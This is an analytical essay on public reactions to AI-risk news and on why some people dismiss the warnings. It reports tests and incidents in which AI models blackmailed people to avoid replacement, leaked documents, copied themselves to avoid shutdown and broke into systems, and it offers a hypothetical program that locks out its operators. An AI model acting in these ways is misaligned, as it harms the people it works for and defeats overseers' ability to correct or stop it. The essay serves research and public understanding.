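Anthropic's own researchers have moved towards this view. Their 2025 report already warned that models might use the affair simply because the prompt mentioned it, as readers of a play expect a gun on the wall to go off. Kutasov and colleagues explain that Claude was continuing a dramatic story, which is close to the comparison with an actor. But this is reassuring only if the model can tell fiction from real work, because an assistant that treats a real inbox as the start of a thriller could send a real threat.

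Summerfield and colleagues consider the objection that the stakes are high enough to justify acting on weak evidence. They answer that the importance of a risk should not change how people judge the evidence for it, and that exaggerated claims could discredit the whole field. They also accept that a model capable of scheming is dangerous even if it has no tendency to scheme, but they think this danger is of a different order because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. The break-in a year later showed that OpenAI's models were not that compliant. OpenAI blamed cheating, persistence with impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and the adoption of other agents' goals. It did not list deceiving its staff, so the incident is better evidence of misaligned behaviour than of scheming.

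The best defence of words like "goal" and "deceive" is that they help people predict what a system will do, and imply nothing about whether it feels anything. This is Dennett's intentional stance. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such words can be part of a reasonable description. Before calling something deception, they want evidence that the system misled someone while keeping an accurate picture of the facts. Researchers could look for this without first deciding whether the system is conscious.

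By that standard, "self-preservation" describes some models better than others. If a model acts to preserve itself, the threat of replacement alone should be enough to trigger blackmail. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 86 per cent of runs under that threat alone. GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent of runs when it also had a conflicting goal, but in about zero per cent without one. In another of Anthropic's tests, GPT-4.1 leaked secret documents in 99 per cent of runs when it had such a goal and faced no threat. "Pursues its assigned goal" predicts GPT-4.1's behaviour much better than "wants to survive", yet Fox 5 listed GPT-4.1 among the models that used blackmail to avoid shutdown.

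Words for feelings are harder to defend in this way. Later in 2025, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* described Claude as having "no thoughts or feelings", but also said that Anthropic's researchers had found patterns of activity they identified as panic when the model recognised that it was about to be shut down. A researcher might use "panic" as a label for activity that tends to come before drastic behaviour, but most people will take it to mean a feeling. They may then assume that the machine acts for itself, as participants did when they read that Corion enjoyed a breeze.

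## Does news of AI risk alarm people?

Reading about the dangers of AI usually makes people a little more worried, at least for the rest of the survey. Describing AI in human terms seems to have much less effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested both in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They asked 815 Americans for their views before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI. Some read excerpts from Anthropic's report on the blackmail tests.

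### Five reading packets

Hou and colleagues recruited people with no training in computer science or AI through Prolific between January and May 2026. They randomly gave each person one of five packets of excerpts from three published articles. Participants took a quiz after each article, and the researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right, so the remaining readers paid closer attention than someone who scrolls past a headline.

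| Packet | Readers | Example of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs, in human terms | 175 | "how they think and make the decisions they do" |
| LLMs, in plain terms | 162 | "the mechanisms behind them" |
| Recommendation systems, in human terms | 191 | "smart engines" |
| Recommendation systems, in plain terms | 190 | "complex sets of algorithms" |
| Dangers of AI | 97 | "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons" |

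Recommendation systems are the programs that choose what Netflix or Amazon suggests next. For each technology, the researchers made two versions of the same neutral articles. The human version used verbs such as "think" and made the AI the one that acts. The plain version used verbs such as "process" and described people using the AI as a tool.

They compared the packets using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the results if there is an effect, divided by their probability if there is none. Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 80 per cent of the time. Eight heads in ten tosses would happen about 30 per cent of the time with the weighted coin and 4.4 per cent with the fair one, so the Bayes factor for weighting is about 7. Five heads would happen 2.6 per cent of the time with the weighted coin and 24.6 per cent with the fair one, which favours the fair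 coin by a factor of about 9.

A Bayes factor can provide evidence that a coin is fair, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to show that it is weighted. This helps when researchers suspect that something makes no difference. Hou and colleagues adopted the convention that a factor above 3 is moderate evidence, one above 10 is strong, and one between a third and 3 is inconclusive.

They compared the human and plain versions on 13 measures, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans may lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. With the two technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, by factors of about 4 to 9, and were inconclusive on the other. For example, ratings of AI's effect on society rose by 0.13 points on a five-point scale after each LLM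 packet.

This is better evidence against a moderate effect than against a tiny one. To calculate a Bayes factor, researchers must say how big the effect would be if it existed, and here they expected about half a point on the five-point questions. When they assumed effects half that size, the Bayes factor in favor of wording about LLMs having no influence on confidence in safety testing fell from 3.1 to 1.7, which is inconclusive. A tiny effect could still add up if people read such wording every day for years.

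Hou and colleagues also did not ask readers whether AI thinks or feels, so describing AI in human terms might have led them to see more mind in it without changing their opinions about risk or jobs. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the companion video did raise ratings of LLMs' mental capacities, though it made claims about companionship that the other videos did not.

The researchers also did not test the wording that critics of the blackmail coverage object to most. They edited only the neutral explanations and left the danger packet unchanged. "Self-preservation" might alarm readers more than "thinks" does, because it suggests a motive for doing harm.

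### What the danger packet changed

The danger packet combined part of a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology, and Anthropic's blackmail report. The table compares its readers' answers with those of the other four groups. All three measures use five-point scales.

| Change in average answer | Danger packet | Other four packets |
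|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Safety testing works | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

The first result is the clearest. Readers answered the same question about society before and after reading, and the Bayes factor for a change in their answers was about 147,000. The other groups became slightly more positive, so people who read the warnings ended up about half a point lower than they probably would have after a neutral text. That is an eighth of the distance from "mostly negative" to "mostly positive".

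The drop in confidence in safety testing is harder to interpret because the questions changed. Before the reading, Hou and colleagues asked how far testing can eliminate flaws, stop hackers and protect people from harm. Afterwards, they asked how far it can prevent misuse, false statements and unexpected outcomes. If people think testing is worse at preventing misuse than at eliminating flaws, their confidence would appear to fall even if nobody changed their mind. The published Bayes factor of 37 does not account for this, because it compares only the danger group's answers before and after.

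The other four groups answered the same two sets of questions and their confidence rose, so the later questions do not seem to have drawn more sceptical answers in general. The danger packet therefore probably did reduce confidence, and by about half a point rather than 0.32. Part of that difference may exist because the neutral packets made their readers more confident, and there was no group that read nothing to compare them with.

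The same check casts doubt on another result. The paper treats the effect on fear of losing control as inconclusive because the danger group's agreement hardly changed. But the later statements were much bolder than the earlier ones. An earlier statement was that people may rely too much on AI, and a later one was that humans may be unable to turn it off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among people who had read the warnings.

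The fairest comparison is with the two LLM groups, because someone who has just read about Netflix suggestions may find it odd to worry about switching them off. The danger group's agreement fell about 0.2 points less than the LLM groups' did. With only 97 readers, this is weak evidence that the warnings increased fear of losing control.

The warnings made readers gloomier about some things but hardly changed their views on whether AI will replace doctors, teachers and other experts. On that question, the evidence favoured no change by a factor of 7. Because the readers saw three articles, nobody can tell whether the blackmail report, Hinton or the comparison with nuclear weapons had the most effect. After eight pages of warnings, readers could also guess which answers the researchers expected.

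Hou and colleagues also conclude that the danger packet led people to describe AI in more human terms. Before and after the reading, participants described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot, and an AI model counted phrases such as "the chatbot wants to help". The researchers call the evidence for an increase strong, but the Bayes factor is 2.671, which is inconclusive by their own convention. Someone who previously thought an increase was as likely as not should now put the chance at about 73 per cent (2.671 ÷ 3.671). In the next paragraph of their paper, they call a factor of 2.893 weak, so either the label or the number may be a mistake.

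The two pictures were also different, and the second may by itself have prompted more descriptions in human terms. The paper gives no counts for each group, so the check that worked for safety testing is not possible here. This experiment does not establish that frightening stories encourage people to talk about AI as if it were a person, though they may well do so.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

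Some critics complain that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each saw five headlines, with a few opening lines, about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, and a fourth saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

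The extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is 6 or 7 per cent of the scale, quite a lot for five headlines. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points.

One result suggested that the extinction headlines distracted people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw the headlines rated the expected impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. If all 69 were false, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck. After they corrected for the number of tests, this result narrowly missed significance. In the third and largest experiment, people who saw the headlines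 rated the expected impact 0.11 points higher, a difference well within the range of chance.

Participants worried more about present harms from the start. They thought AI was more capable of causing these harms than of causing a catastrophe, and more likely to do so within ten years. Yet they gave the two kinds of risk similar scores for the impact each would have if it happened. Similar scores are strange if one of the risks could end humanity, and they suggest that some people did not take the extinction scenarios literally.

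These experiments are good evidence that extinction warnings do not distract individual readers. Institutions may be different, because a survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, while a newspaper has limited front-page space and a regulator has limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

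### Fear, hope and support for rules

A longer text can affect readers more than a headline, and its tone may matter. A master's student at Oxford randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three of the groups each read a different article about how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article focused on the danger, another on promising efforts to prevent it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

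The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Of those who read it, 9 per cent gave the risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2 per cent of those who read no article, and they were a third as likely to give it the lowest. However, readers found the fearful article less credible, which limited its effect.

The fearful article had no such advantage in winning support for regulation. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would oversee AI much as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines, and the differences between them could be chance. If anything, the hopeful article increased support the most, apparently because its readers had more faith that regulation would work. The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most, perhaps because people who expect regulation to work have less reason to want a pause.

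The student also asked people what they planned to do. Those who had read the fearful or the hopeful article said they were more likely to look for further information and to bring up the subject with others in the next six months. Both effects were small, and nobody checked whether the conversations took place.

Participants were randomly assigned, so the comparisons with the fourth group are fairly trustworthy. The comparison between fear and hope is weaker, because the study used only one article for each tone and the articles may have differed in other ways. The student also acknowledged testing many outcomes without firm predictions, which makes chance findings more likely. The explanations based on credibility and faith in regulation are weaker still, because they depend on correlations between participants' own answers.

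### The same people, before and after

Some studies report much larger effects, but they have no comparison group. In *AI x risk in the news* ("x risk" is short for existential risk), an item from The Economist raised concern by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, about four times the effect of the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. A full news item should have more influence than a few headlines. But people who answer the same question twice within minutes also know that the researchers are looking for a change, and some will report one to please them.

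An earlier study, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, surveyed 500 Dutch and American people in groups of 50. On one measure, between 26 and 64 per cent became more aware of the risk, depending on what they read or watched. On another, the researchers counted a higher estimate of the risk as an effect and a lower one as no effect. People rarely give the same estimate twice, so some estimates would rise and others fall by chance, but this method counts only the rises.

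In a larger study with the same basic design, *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about harm from AI, and every story increased concern. The consistency is encouraging, but without a comparison group it is unclear how much of the increase came from the stories and how much from answering the questions twice.

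The same problem affects a survey at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised objections, before taking questions. Respondents estimated the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 per cent before the event to 70 per cent after it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

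The audience chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, most (54) chose the same range twice, while 29 moved up and six moved down. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, which gives a better idea of the change than the median, because the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another.

| Had heard about the risk before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
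|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views moved the most, but this is only weak evidence that the general public would be easier to persuade than this audience, because these newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. The result for experts means very little because it comes from two people.

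The audience was already unusually concerned about AI risk before Soares spoke. Their median estimate was 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, although the researchers were not asked to assume unimpeded development. About 93 per cent of the audience agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll.

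About half of the roughly 180 people in the room did not complete both surveys. Forty of them answered only the first, and any who left because they were unconvinced would be missing from the results. Soares was the speaker and an author of both the book and the study. The results are reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can shift the views of some interested people, but they cannot show how the public would respond.

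### Which messages make people want to act

A message can worry people without getting them to do anything. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the warnings that would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction.

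They used maximum difference scaling. Each participant saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets, seeing each message about three times on average. This method stops people from rating everything highly. Each message's score depends on how often people picked it as most or least compelling.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons had modest scores, and those about extinction scored lowest overall. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health might have scored higher without one unpopular message about a chatbot therapist, since a theme's score can depend heavily on three sentences.

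These scores only compare the messages with each other. People have to pick the most and least compelling messages even if all 18, or none, would persuade them to sign a petition. Extinction messages could therefore come last and still have an effect. In the Oxford experiment, articles about catastrophic risk increased support for regulation compared with reading nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public.

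It is also unclear whether messages about jobs would lead to much political action. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. Many saw it as their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs could therefore do best in the test but lead people to retrain rather than protest.

Internet searches are closer to real behaviour. Trippenbach and colleagues report that few people searched for "AI extinction" even after prominent scientists and executives warned about it in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The timing suggests that reports of individual deaths can prompt an interest in regulation that the extinction warnings did not, although other events in the same weeks may have contributed.

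The four researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on public issues, including the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI. They have an interest in finding messages that work, and they recommend the strategy that their test supports. But they had no obvious reason to want the message about extinction to do poorly. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

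### When a warning becomes a real event

The break-in at Hugging Face gave campaigners a real incident to talk about. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes using this story to argue for regulation. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message to show how they feel about it.

Engagious held separate sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced them with an account of the break-in, which the firm says had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

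Conservatives may have been harder to convince because fewer of them were worried to begin with. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. People may also doubt a warning about AI from someone who sells it, whereas a break-in at a real company is harder to dismiss.

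The difference between July and August is weak evidence that the break-in made the case more persuasive, because Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which was received much better, and admitted that the dangers sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. The firm's summary also mentions the model "engaging in deception", although OpenAI's account of the causes did not include deceiving its staff. Some of the horror may have been a response to a more sinister story than the one OpenAI told.

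The document gives no number of participants, no dial scores and no sponsor. Focus groups are usually small, and one talkative member can influence the rest. Without knowing who paid for the work, readers cannot judge whether the client wanted a particular answer. The tests can suggest why people respond to a message, but they cannot show how many Americans would respond the same way.

Participants in the July sessions supported all six proposed rules, such as government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives liked specific rules better than the general idea of more regulation. The support from participants who weren't worried complicates the campaigners' plan, because people may not need to be alarmed to agree with a sensible-sounding rule. Alarm might still affect how much they care whether the rule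 passes.

### Does the worry last?

These studies measured immediate reactions, and none asked the same people again on another day. Most measured concern without asking whether people would act on it.

| Study | Concern | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Views of AI's effect on society, safety testing and loss of control | Not measured |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Ratings of catastrophic and present harms | Included a petition, but the article reports no result for it |
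| Fearful and hopeful articles | Perceived risk | Plans to read more and talk to others |
| Kestin and Soares | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Not measured |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Not measured | Which message would do most to prompt action |
| Engagious | Reactions to a script | Support for rules, but no action |

None of these studies can show whether the reaction fades by the next morning or lasts for years. An experiment with one article also cannot show whether repeated news would sustain the worry, strengthen it, or lead people to get used to it.

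National surveys, including AIMS, show growing concern over several years. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. A month later, Reuters published *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

News of blackmail tests and break-ins may not be why people worry about AI, because they have had many other reasons to worry, including jobs, data centres and their children's schoolwork. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. A month after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, most of the people in the August dial tests had never heard of it.

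## Why do some people dismiss warnings about AI?

Most people who dismiss warnings about AI give reasons that are unrelated to machine minds. In 2023 the most common reason was that other problems, such as climate change, matter more. Only a few people said that AI cannot be dangerous because it has no feelings or does only what humans program it to do, though more may believe this.

People who see little danger are now a minority in the United States. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reports a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will cause human extinction, including 17 per cent who thought it almost certain.

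### What 342 sceptics said

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Many prominent scientists and executives signed it. The research group Rethink Priorities found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed.

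To find out why people disagreed, Rethink Priorities put the statement to 1,101 more American adults from Prolific and asked them to explain their answers in their own words. One researcher sorted by theme the 342 answers from people who disagreed, and a second reviewed the sorting. An answer could count towards several themes. The shares below come from its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The last column is an interpretation based on the sample answers.

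| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Rests on a belief about machine minds? |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | No |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Not by itself |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Sometimes |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% | Often |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | No |
| AI is not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough | 5.0% | Yes |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | No |
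| AI has no body | 0.6% | No |

The themes about control and ability have the most to do with machine minds. One person wrote that AI had no reason to take over because it doesn't feel emotion, and another that it "will only do as programed". Together, the two themes cover at most about 47 people, or 4 per cent of everyone surveyed. Some of these people simply expected regulation to keep AI safe, which is a reason unrelated to machine minds.

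However, these figures show how many people explicitly mentioned a reason, which may be far fewer than believe it. Someone who thinks AI is just a tool might write only that climate change is more urgent. The researchers also warn that people may not know why they disagree and may think of a reason afterwards.

Many of the 342 people did not dismiss the danger of AI altogether. Some objected only to the comparison with nuclear war, and others thought AI would do serious harm short of extinction. The most common objection was that other problems are more pressing, which the statement may have prompted by naming two of them. Younger people raised this objection more often than older people (43 versus 28 per cent), perhaps because many had climate change in mind.

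The study had no category for distrust of the people giving the warning. The closest category was science fiction, in which one person suggested that "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies". Rethink Priorities did not ask about trust, so its results cannot show how many people disagreed because of who had signed the statement.

### Newer evidence on the same reasons

No newer study seems to sort the public's reasons in the same way. YouGov has since used an AI interviewer to ask people about AI in open-ended conversations, and reports that participants wanted AI kept "firmly under human control". But they had chosen to chat with an AI, so they may not represent the public, and wanting people to control AI doesn't mean they believe people already do.

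Some AI experts also think of AI as a tool. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI. Thirty-seven per cent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 35 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who held either belief tended to hold the other, and to think that others overstate the risk of catastrophe.

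These shares are much higher than in the 2023 study, probably in part because it is easier to agree with a statement than to think of it unprompted. The experts who worried least also knew least about AI safety research. Reading such research might make people worry more, or people already worried might be more likely to read it. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited took part, so the percentages may not represent AI experts in general.

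Members of the public also disagree about what AI can already do. In autumn 2025, a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, included 16 questions about AI's abilities. The institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under half knew that AI can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Among people who scored high on these questions, 79 per cent considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of low scorers.

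The institute presents this as evidence that people who know more about AI worry more, but the score partly measures worry, because people earned points for saying that AI can deceive and resist shutdown. Someone who thinks of AI as a passive tool would miss those points and also have less reason to fear extinction. The result is therefore better evidence that concern is linked to beliefs about what AI does than that general knowledge produces concern.

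### From "no mind" to "no danger"

The argument that AI is safe because it has no mind has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems feel nothing.
2. Something that feels nothing cannot want anything.
3. Something that wants nothing will not do harm unless a person uses it to do harm.
4. Therefore AI systems are not dangerous in themselves.

Some people dismiss warnings about AI because they believe a machine can't feel anything or wish anyone harm. They may well be right about that, but such a machine can still be dangerous. Imagine a program that runs a hydroelectric dam. Its owner has told it to earn as much as possible from selling electricity, so it compares plans by expected revenue. Before a storm, it can release water early and earn $90,000, or keep the reservoir full until evening, when prices are higher, and earn $100,000. The second plan has a one in 20 chance of flooding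 the town downstream. The program has no ill will towards the town, but it chooses the second plan because its calculation leaves out flood damage.

The argument seems convincing because "want" has two meanings, but neither makes both the second and third premises true. If wanting means feeling a desire, the second premise is true but the third is false, since the dam program desires nothing and still endangers the town. If wanting means choosing whatever leads to a certain result, the third premise is more plausible but the second is false, because the program wants revenue in this sense without feeling anything.

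The program might also resist its operators without fearing them. If they usually take over during storms and release water, a plan that locks them out would earn more money, and a program capable of finding that plan would choose it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) explain the general idea, called instrumental convergence, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals may pursue both.

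Someone could reply that the real danger is human error, because the owner gave the program a careless instruction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing human error would prevent many harms. But blaming the owner doesn't lessen the harm to the people in the flooded town, and if every careless instruction counts as human error, so does nearly every accident with any technology. People still need to study how such systems fail in order to know which errors to avoid.

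Some people also dismiss the danger because they believe people can simply switch AI off, whether or not it has a mind. But that works only if people notice the problem in time and understand how serious it is. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in but did not act on them in time.

### Does talk of goals mislead?

A better reason for scepticism is that chatbots may not have goals in the way the dam program does. Somebody wrote the formula that the dam program maximises, so its owner can work out what it will do in the next storm. A language model has no such formula covering everything it might do in an office. Saying that it "has a goal" only summarises its past behaviour, and it may behave differently in a new situation.

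Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) contrasts the views of two computer scientists. Geoffrey Hinton argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute replies that intelligence does not work this way. A person who goes to fetch a cup of coffee does not try to gather all the world's resources or make sure nobody can stop them.

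Mitchell's example shows that an intelligent agent need not pursue its goals single-mindedly. But people who fetch coffee also care about their friends, the law and avoiding embarrassment, which limits what they will do to get it. Safety researchers are trying to find out whether AI systems have similar limits.

The essay also shows how talk of goals can mislead an audience. In a 2025 lecture, Hinton described a chatbot that had copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced, and said it really didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine traces the story to a test by Apollo Research, in which researchers had told the model that it must achieve its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card. People who heard only the lecture might expect the model to resist shutdown whatever its instructions.

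Sometimes a system does more harm than its supposed goal would suggest. In the Hugging Face break-in, many of the agents carried on for days after finding the hidden answer, which would be surprising if the answer was all they wanted. If talk of goals is unreliable, people should be less confident both that AI will seize power and that it will stay within its instructions.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist quoted in the essay, goes further than Mitchell. He thinks a machine could care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, which must keep itself going or fall apart. A chatbot's existence doesn't depend in this way on what it writes. This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots care about surviving, but the dam program didn't need to care about anything to lock out its operators.

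Quanta Magazine concludes that people have no reason to fear AI tricking them to avoid shutdown unless someone tells it to. That exception is large, because every day companies give AI agents goals and the means to pursue them. Mitchell herself says that an AI with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it were only playing a role.

### Are the warnings advertising?

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to make them seem powerful. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, calls the warnings "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Some AI enthusiasts make the same complaint. *Why People Don't Trust AI and What to Do About It*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses leading companies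 of comparing AI to nuclear weapons for effect, and warns that frightened voters may support laws that hold AI back.

The story about GPT-4 and TaskRabbit supports part of this charge. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's report on the model left out that researchers had told it to use TaskRabbit, given it a false name and helped it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari then repeated the story on television as an example of AI manipulating people. The omission made the model seem more independent than it was, but this does not prove that OpenAI left out the details to impress customers.

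Critics can also be too quick to suspect a publicity campaign. In February 2026 the Internet Governance Project criticised a Wall Street Journal article about an AI that had "bullied" an engineer after he rejected its code. The project treated a large photograph of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a clue to where the story had come from. It raised sensible questions, such as whether a human had told the AI to react angrily, but did not answer them. It made a stronger case when it argued more generally that researchers who look only for dangerous behaviour have an incentive to find it, and that newspapers rarely report that nothing happened.

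Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies gain much from fear of AI. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products, and frightening the public tends to attract regulation. In 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators, which a company would have little reason to do if it wanted to advertise the dangers of its products. One of Swoboda's colleagues on the paper works for the Future of Life Institute and so has a stake in the argument, as the critics do.

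Companies may well stress how powerful future AI will be while playing down their own mistakes. A warning is therefore more believable when it makes the company look careless as well as powerful. OpenAI's August account of the break-in describes missed warning signs, which would not help promote the company.

Bender also thinks the warnings distract people from harms such as environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this among individual readers, though companies might still use the warnings to steer discussions with politicians.

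People who don't work for AI companies also face suspicion. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could end humanity. Fortune (2026) reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of spreading fear without "actual proof and receipts", and that another journalist noted he had revealed no private information. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes similar doubts about a survey of AI researchers, which arose because the group that ran it had received money from funders concerned about extinction. Asking for evidence and checking who paid for a survey are reasonable, but neither a vague warning nor a funder with a stake in the subject shows that the danger is unreal.

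### Whom do people trust?

Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, but this does not necessarily make them dismiss warnings about AI. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) describes a poll of 1,088 people about nine industry leaders. A majority distrusted each leader to act responsibly, ranging from 65 per cent for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81 per cent for Palantir's Alex Karp. About 75 per cent distrusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who is known for his warnings. Someone who thinks Amodei is irresponsible may doubt his warnings, but may also be more afraid of what his company is building.

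People trust academics more than companies, although they trust AI scientists less than other scientists. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports average trustworthiness scores of 2.97 for AI scientists, about 3.6 for scientists in general and 3.62 for climate scientists. The score for AI scientists hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. In the Future of Life Institute survey, people trusted university researchers and international bodies most for guidance on AI safety.

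One in five people in that survey trusted nobody for such guidance. The share was 30 per cent among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects and 35 per cent among those who had never used AI. If distrust mainly led people to dismiss the danger, it should be less common among the most concerned, not more. But the survey cannot show whether distrust causes worry or the reverse.

Most Americans also have little faith in their government to deal with AI. In a Pew survey in February 2026, 67 per cent had little or no confidence that it could regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, according to The Next Web (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that more people expected AI to have a negative effect on society than a positive one. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026),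 31 per cent of respondents in the United States trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 81 per cent in Singapore and a global average of 54 per cent.

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measures each institution's net trust, the share of people who trust it to use AI responsibly minus the share who don't. AI companies scored −14, ahead of the federal government and news organisations (−22). Americans may therefore hear AI companies' warnings through news organisations they trust even less than the companies themselves.

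In these polls, people said whom they trust to build, use or regulate AI, or to give advice about it. None of the polls tested whether people would believe a particular warning. Researchers could test this more directly by giving everyone the same warning and randomly varying whether it came from a company, a university or a government.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study seems to have measured people's beliefs about machine minds, then shown them a real safety finding and recorded their reactions. Beliefs need to be measured first because a story about an AI that blackmails someone could itself persuade readers that AI has a mind. *How AI's Self-Prolongation Influences People's Perceptions of Its Autonomous Mind* investigates this effect in the case of an AI that acts to prolong its own existence.

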